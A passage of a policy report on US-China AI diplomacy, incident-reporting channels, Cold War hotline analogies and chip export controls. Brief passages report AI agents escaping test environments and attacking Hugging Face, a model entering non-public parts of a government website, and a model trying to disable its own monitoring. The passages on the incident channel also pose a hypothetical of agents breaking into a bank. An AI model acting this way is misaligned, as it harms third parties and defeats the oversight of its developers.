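Some diplomats and lawyers defend weak agreements as a necessary first stage. The Council of Europe's feasibility study, which Stoyanova summarises, favoured a loose framework because detailed rules might be premature, more states would agree to be bound by a loose framework, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. A weak agreement can also give rivals a shared set of facts and get their officials used to dealing with each other. If the danger grows, the rivals can tighten the existing treaty instead of negotiating a new one.

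There is some evidence that multilateral efforts can produce a shared account of AI's risks. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs with advice from experts nominated by about thirty countries, including China. Negotiators would need something like it before they could agree on what to limit. But the United States, which has the most compute, declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

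Contact between governments is also patchy. Officials who test models compare methods through the network of government AI safety institutes that grew from the Seoul summit, but China was left out of it.

The protection of the ozone layer is the best example of later tightening. Under the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to share research but did not have to cut production of any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out.

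The weak convention helped by giving countries a place to negotiate, but other things probably mattered more. Scientists could measure the damage. DuPont, the largest producer, realized it could sell substitutes. The United States, the leading producer country, had already banned most aerosol sprays containing these gases and was pushing for international cuts. In AI, the leading producer country opposes international limits, and developers of frontier models have no substitute they could switch to without losing much.

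How a treaty can be changed also matters. A two-thirds majority of parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up cuts to chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds the rest. An amendment to the Council of Europe convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so one reluctant government could block any tightening. Willing parties could still write a separate agreement among themselves.

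The conventional weapons treaty is a closer match for AI, because it deals with weapons that armies want. It began in 1980 with three protocols and now has five. One bans blinding laser weapons. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, cites this ban to argue that early action works, because governments adopted it in 1995, before the weapons had spread. The United States and China both accepted the ban, but neither had come to depend on blinding lasers, so they gave up little.

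Agreement on landmines was harder to reach. In 1996 the parties strengthened the treaty's protocol on mines, and the United States and China accepted the new version. Many other governments thought it was still too weak, so they negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the treaty, which neither country joined. Supporters of a ban on cluster bombs also concluded a separate treaty, in 2008, and talks on a milder protocol within the original treaty collapsed in 2011.

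Frontier AI looks much more like landmines than blinding lasers, because the United States and China are already building it and expect to gain from it. Weak agreements have become stricter when the strongest states wanted the change or had little to lose, and for now both countries think they have a great deal to lose.

An alarming event could change that, as the discovery of the ozone hole did. The break-in at Hugging Face is perhaps the closest example so far, but it has not led to a new international rule.

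## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials report a wider understanding on military decisions, reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, but China's official account of that meeting doesn't mention it. None of these agreements is a treaty, and none limits how either country trains AI models.

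After most of these meetings, the two governments published separate summaries, called readouts, instead of a joint text. Each government chooses what to include, so a point in both readouts is much stronger evidence of agreement than a point in only one.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The two sides had different aims, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a security risk to manage. China's foreign ministry brought the CAC and several other agencies, and seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done.

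*Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". Their readouts had little else in common. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and asked for the UN to have a leading role. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the results as modest.

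After Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, that August, Beijing indicated that a second round was coming (Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024)), but it never took place. When the two governments agreed to try again in May 2026, they had gone two years without an official AI dialogue, which Xiao calls remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

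Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments reported this in similar words, so it is the two countries' firmest understanding on military AI.

The Lima statement is also narrow. It covers the decision to launch but not the radar, satellites and intelligence analysis that inform that decision. A president could keep full control of the decision and still order a strike because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead. The statement didn't require Washington to change its policy, since it had adopted the same one in 2022,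 and neither side offered a way to check the other's compliance.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing on May 14 and 15 (Heritage Foundation, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). No American president had visited China since 2017.

The outcome on AI was the leaders' agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry announced the agreement on May 19 and described the dialogue's purpose broadly as promoting AI's development and improving its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

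The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the two countries to work out "best practices" for keeping AI models away from non-state actors, Semafor reported. That would be an awkward subject for Beijing, because anyone, including a criminal gang, can download China's best open-weight models. Semafor also found that opinion in Washington on the talks did not split neatly by party. Some people saw value in a channel of communication but didn't much trust China, while others thought talking could backfire.

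### Washington, September 2026

Bessent took up AI again on September 20, when he met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that they also discussed AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

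After Xi's state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, both governments published their results. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight points of consensus, the seventh of which is on AI.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts on AI together, and they nearly match. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

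The two governments' accounts differ most over the name. The White House called the forum the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and reported that the leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text calls it the AI dialogue and mentions no change of name. Trump's officials apply "super intelligence" to advanced AI in general, so the difference is probably only a nuisance for now. It would be a bigger problem in a treaty, because most researchers use the term to mean AI far more capable than humans, and a lawyer could argue that no "SI incident" has ever happened.

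The dialogue commits the two governments only to exchanging views. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry also played down the dialogue. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) describes a reporter asking Guo whether China had now accepted America's narrower focus on safety and warnings. Guo avoided the question and repeated Beijing's usual preference for the UN.

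Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but cited analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### What would happen after an AI incident?

Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and break into a Chinese bank. The company has to notice and tell the American government. Someone there has to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report through the channel, and send a message. Someone in Beijing then has to read it, believe it and decide what to do. Public statements about the channel cover only sending the message.

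Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted this in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* as soon as the White House published its fact sheet, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still true in mid-November.

Recent accidents show why the definition matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. China was not the victim in either case, and the Australian one would probably not meet the national security threshold that the Americans had proposed. But Chinese officials might well want to know that American agents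 were getting out of their test environments. A model's attempt to disable its own monitoring is even less likely to qualify if the developer catches it and nobody outside the laboratory is harmed.

It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Bessent's Treasury has led for the United States, and his main counterpart, He Lifeng, runs China's economic policy. Neither is an obvious choice to judge in an emergency whether a runaway AI agent or a foreign intelligence service carried out a cyberattack.

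The third gap is what happens after an alert. The governments have not announced whether the recipient must acknowledge it, whether the sender must hand over technical records, or whether anyone must shut the model down. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China shares this worry and suggests that the two countries agree on terminology and run scenario exercises, together or in parallel. Such exercises could reveal whether either government has yet to decide who should respond to an alert.

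Even a well-designed channel would depend on what companies tell their governments. American developers have no federal duty to report accidents, so the White House could learn from the news that an AI system had escaped.

Governments also have reasons not to warn each other. Warning a rival about a runaway model reveals roughly what the model can do and that its safeguards failed. If the rival hasn't noticed an attack by the model, the government giving the warning would be admitting to something it might otherwise never have to explain. The channel is most likely to work when the rival is about to find out anyway and might assume the attack was deliberate.

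### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Bessent said in New York on November 10 that work on the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release would be a useful subject, since Chinese regulators already review public chatbots before launch. But only the American side has listed these topics.

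A week later the governments still hadn't announced a date. As of December 5, neither appears to have reported a session. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, so it is unclear whether they kept to the schedule.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. According to China's official account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Yang and Wang 2026, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*). Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a term that appears in the account only in reports of his words. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan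 for the relationship as a whole.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" for AI, but had not discussed what the minimum would be, which leaves companies with nothing to comply with (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The official Chinese account mentions no guardrails or specific mechanism. Trump may simply have been describing Xi's remark about human control in his own words. It was still a small change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On the same day as the NBC interview, however, he also said that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence.

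Bessent said on CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans "involved" whenever AI makes a military decision, and not to let AI be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

These are two different rules. The first would bar a drone from choosing a target by itself, while the second would allow it as long as a single drone strike did not count as a "major" action. Later in the interview Bessent spoke only of major operations, so the second is probably closer to what he meant. The word "involved" is just as vague. It could describe a general who plans an operation with AI advice, or a lieutenant who has ten seconds to approve each target on a list.

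Beijing's account leaves out the military understanding. Xi may well have agreed to it, since it fits both the Lima statement and his public remarks about human control. But the United States would find it hard to hold China to a promise that only an American official has described. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted nine days later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

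As of December 5, Trump and Xi planned to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to discuss tariffs and a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes both as products of the earlier summits. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

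### Lessons from the Cold War hotline

Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the link, and it opened that August. Operators on both sides sent test messages around the clock to check that it worked.

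The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

Leaders decided for themselves when to use the hotline. But in a less famous agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon had to do everything it could to make it harmless. The agreement therefore specified which incidents count and what the responsible country must do next, two of the things missing from the AI channel.

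### Lessons from the Incidents at Sea agreement

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were following each other so closely that they sometimes collided. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, hit Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed in Moscow on May 25, 1972, among other things banned captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and required them to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. Officers from the two navies met every year to review violations. Serious incidents reportedly fell from more than a hundred a year to about forty by the mid-1970s.

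An AI version might ban companies from testing hacking agents on networks connected to the internet, and have experts from both countries review every escape once a year. This would go further than the present channel because it would change behaviour before an accident as well as explain the accident afterwards.

The comparison is limited because sailors usually obey their captain, whereas an escaped AI agent may ignore its developer's instructions. The two navies also controlled the ships, while private companies develop most frontier AI. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control developed to address threats between states, and that AI adds threats from non-state groups and from AI systems that don't do what their developers intended.

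Moscow also answered American messages, which China has not always done. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him. In August 2022 China cancelled regular military talks to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese officers have sometimes objected that these arrangements make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast. An AI channel doesn't raise that problem, but Beijing could close it in the next quarrel over Taiwan or chips.

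### Accidents and capabilities

Neither Cold War agreement weakened either side or was meant to. The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 warheads when the hotline opened to around 40,000 in the mid-1980s, and the Soviet navy kept growing after the 1972 agreement. Both governments wanted to avoid a war that neither had chosen, and they could agree in large part because neither had to give up any weapons.

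Limits on weapons required separate agreements. On May 26, 1972, the day after the naval agreement, Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the missile defence treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both set numerical limits that each side could check by satellite.

China and the United States have nothing like that for AI. Their understandings on nuclear and military decisions constrain AI in one of the four senses, by limiting particular uses. The incident channel comes close to a safety measure, but it only provides for governments to talk to each other and places no requirements on companies. No agreement between the two countries slows development or caps the size of a training run.

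The dialogue could lead to stricter measures. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with a short list of technical problems, and discussing red lines and restrictions on releasing models only after the two sides have built some trust. It also recommends keeping talks about export controls separate. That is sensible advice, but Bessent and He have so far discussed AI in the same meetings as tariffs. This approach would also take time, and the two governments have not publicly confirmed a second session of formal AI talks in the two and a half years since Geneva.

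## Can chip export controls constrain China without its consent?

While the two governments talk, the United States already limits Chinese AI without Beijing's consent. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls have made computing power scarce and expensive in China, and have probably slowed Chinese developers by some months. But they contain no rules about how a developer should test a model or what it must do if the model is dangerous.

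### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia designs its H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute, in California but owns no factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using lithography, which projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while older machines use light of 193 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. They cost around $200 million each, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China.

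The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which uses stacks of memory chips to supply data fast enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on one base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

Chinese companies work on every step but trail at the hardest ones. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, uses ASML's older machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times. This method produced the processor in a Huawei phone that startled US officials in August 2023, but it is slow and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Chinese memory makers are a few years behind the Korean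 ones.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to claim authority over chips that never enter the country, such as an H200 shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai. The rule applies American export law to an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that relies on certain American equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory has machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so the rule covers nearly every advanced chip.

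In 2020 the Commerce Department applied the rule to chips that Huawei had designed, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. TSMC could hardly have refused, because it can't run its factories without American machines and spare parts. In 2024 the department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, extended the approach to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they have similar controls.

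The system depends on manufacturers knowing who their customers are. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million unpackaged AI processors from TSMC by ordering through other companies. The bureau responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the bureau trusts its designer.

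### From the first controls to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the original rule of October 7, 2022, which restricted chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia had responded to the original rule with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips. The H800 was legal to export to China for about a year, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

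The 2023 revision dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then built the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400. The chip was poor for training models, but its very fast memory made it good for running them.

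The Trump administration has gone back and forth on chip sales to China. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it again that summer in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, from January 2026, put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The chips pass through the United States on their way to China, and the United States charges a 25 percent import tariff on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the chips are routed through the country and taxed as imports.

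The licences could have changed the balance of computing power considerably. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. By May 11, 2026, the bureau had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips, working together, could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in three or four days. However, no single company would have had all of them, and approved chips are not necessarily delivered.

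These figures became public only because Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released them in November. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) adds that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens. Nvidia says its shipments were legal and authorised. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relies on three unnamed people, reports that the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

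### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company doesn't need to own a chip to train a model on it. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. American law did not forbid this. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, a rule restated in May in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But an Indonesian company could buy the chips and rent them out.

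On November 16, 2026, under pressure from a scandal, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The scandal also divided the cabinet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had been slow to act on Megaspeed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pointedly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the new rule.

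The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

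Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, in one data centre or a group of linked ones. At a realistic training speed, that many H200s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule should stop anyone from renting a frontier-sized cluster without a licence. But the same chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. INF Tech's arrangement in Jakarta would have been roughly seven times the threshold.

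The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre operator can't import chips for a local bank and later let Alibaba use them.

A Chinese developer could get around the rule by renting from several small data centres that aren't linked, though training one large model across them would be difficult. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use. ByteDance needs a great many chips to recommend videos on TikTok, and someone would have to check that it doesn't also use those chips to train Doubao.

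### How short of chips are Chinese developers?

The best evidence that the controls have worked is the roughly sevenfold American advantage in computing power. Part of that advantage comes from American companies spending far more. But in November 2025 Tencent, a wealthy company, said it would invest less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips.

Chinese developers have complained about the chip shortage for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Executives have reasons to say such things, since doing so excuses a weaker model and may help get the controls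 lifted. DeepSeek's technical paper on V3.2, published in December 2025, is harder to dismiss. In it, the company admitted that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models and attributed this to training it with less compute.

Domestic production has not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000, partly because it counted Huawei's stock of processors from TSMC. Even by high estimates of output, China is far behind once chip quality is counted. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, calculated in December 2025 that Huawei's production that year would amount to 5 percent of Nvidia's in total computing power. He forecast that the share would fall to 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

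Smuggling helps China get around the controls, but nobody knows how much. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By May 2026, the bureau had approved licences for six times that many chips.

By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not license for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Smugglers are evidently getting some Blackwell chips into China, but not enough to meet demand, or the price would have come down.

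### Why did China buy so few H200s?

In a CNBC interview on November 20, Bessent argued that the United States didn't need to restrict H200 chips any further. He described a "paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s". According to AsiaOne, he explained that China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese companies want H200s. If they didn't, the controls would matter much less than their supporters think. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested buyers, although an application is not an order. Server prices have tripled, which is a better sign of demand. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

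The main obstacle was the Chinese government. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The Information had earlier reported that officials told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run finished models where possible.

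The figure of 600,000 deserves some caution. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Earlier sales could account for some of the rest, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. AsiaOne also reports that Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and that Kress did not explain why.

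So Bessent was probably right about Beijing's motive but wrong to treat the result as a lack of demand. Beijing rations American chips, letting some in for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and reserving much of the remaining market for Huawei and other domestic makers. Part of the present shortage is therefore China's own choice. Washington can't get much in return for the H200 when Beijing is already turning it away. Blackwell chips or EUV machines might be worth more to Beijing.

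### Distillation

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. The developer sends many questions to, say, Claude, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from good solutions instead of finding them by trial and error.

DeepSeek measured the benefit in its 2025 paper on its R1 model. It trained a mid-sized Alibaba model on examples that R1 had helped produce, and the trained model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek used large-scale trial-and-error training instead.

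In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training data. Even a small amount of such material can be valuable because producing it took so much computing power.

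Chip controls don't stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. A developer in Beijing that distils Claude benefits from American chips in an American data centre for the price of a subscription. Anthropic and OpenAI can verify their customers, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide their models' reasoning, but they can't easily tell a developer that distils carefully from an ordinary heavy user.

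Distillation doesn't remove the need for chips, though. A developer that copies another's model must first train a capable base model, and it needs more chips to serve its users. It also can't copy an ability that no available model has yet, so a company relying on distillation alone would always lag behind.

### Does a small gap mean the controls failed?

A large difference in computing power normally produces a fairly short delay. The controls could therefore be having a large effect on China's computing power even though, as critics often point out, the best Chinese models are only months behind.

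Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- or fivefold a year, and that better methods made each unit of compute about three times as productive every year. Together, these increase effective compute roughly 13-fold a year. A developer with the same methods and a seventh of the compute would be about nine months behind the leader, since 13 to the power of 0.75 is about 7. A gap of three to nine months is therefore close to what a sevenfold disadvantage would produce, with distillation and good engineering making up some of the difference. This estimate is crude because it assumes that both sides put the same share of their compute into training, and because the growth rates may have changed since 2024.

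The controls also work slowly, because chips bought legally, like DeepSeek's H800s, stay useful for years. Test scores measure a developer's best model, not how many customers the developer can serve or how many experiments its researchers have to skip, which is where Lin felt the shortage.

None of this proves that the controls succeeded, because the Chinese AI industry might have trailed by nine months even with free access to Nvidia's chips. A better test would be whether the gap changes when the supply of chips does. The rule on rented computing may allow such a test in 2027, if the bureau enforces it.

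### What do the controls cost?

Supporters argue that the controls give American developers time to work on safety without losing the lead, and give the two governments time to negotiate. They also say Washington could trade access to chips for a Chinese commitment. So far, though, it has licensed the H200 in return for a 25 percent tariff and security assurances about the buyers, when it could have asked Beijing to make developers register large training runs.

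The most common objection is that the controls push China to make its own chips. Beijing wanted to do that long before 2022, and its first national chip fund dates from 2014. The controls did give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and in 2024 Beijing set up a third fund worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. But the case for selling also weakened in 2026. Advocates of the H200 licences had argued that sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but Beijing saw that danger and restricted imports. It seems set on self-sufficiency whether or not Washington allows sales.

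Retaliation has been more painful. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. China also refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. After Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, a shortage of magnets forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week. That October China announced much wider controls, in effect its own foreign direct product rule, under which even a foreign-made product could need Chinese permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value. China suspended the wider controls a few weeks later as part of a trade truce, and the United States suspended a recent extension of its blacklist.

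The controls may also make a safety agreement harder to reach. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think Washington stretches the idea of national security and used the Huang affair as a pretext for controls it already wanted. Global Times is a state newspaper and would be expected to print this, but American policy gives the accusation some support. In the text of the November rule, Washington justifies the controls by the danger that China will use AI for weapons, spying, cyberattacks and disinformation, with little mention of accidents or loss of human control. And the US government, which considered the H200 too dangerous for China in 2024, was allowing its sale there two years later in return for a quarter of the price.

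### Slowing a developer and regulating one

Suppose two Chinese companies each obtain 10,000 H200s. American export controls would treat them identically even if one tested whether its new model could help someone build biological weapons, found a problem and held the model back, while the other posted its model's weights online without testing anything.

A shortage of chips might even make careless companies more common. Safety testing takes computing power, and a developer that can barely serve its paying customers will be tempted to cut back on testing. The controls also leave American developers free to train whatever they like. If the danger comes from the world's most capable model, slowing the country in second place does little to reduce it, except perhaps by easing the pressure on the leader to hurry.

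Export licences could carry safety conditions. The bureau will review applications to rent computing power to Chinese companies case by case, and it could require the customer to agree to test its models and report accidents before granting approval. This would regulate Chinese developers from outside without strictly needing Beijing's consent. But Beijing could tell its companies to refuse, as it has already told them to limit their purchases of H200s. The conditions would also reach only developers that wanted American chips badly enough to accept them, since a company training on Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia would not need a licence.

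## How could compliance with an AI agreement be checked?

Only an agreement that Beijing accepted could limit a company that trains on Huawei's chips. Neither government would trust the other to comply without checking. Inspectors could probably monitor large declared data centres, and satellites can find most large undeclared ones. A smaller, deliberately hidden data centre would be much harder to find, and a government could use it to break a strict limit on training within days. Nobody has verified an AI agreement yet, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, engineering proposals and the history of arms control.

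### The MIRI draft

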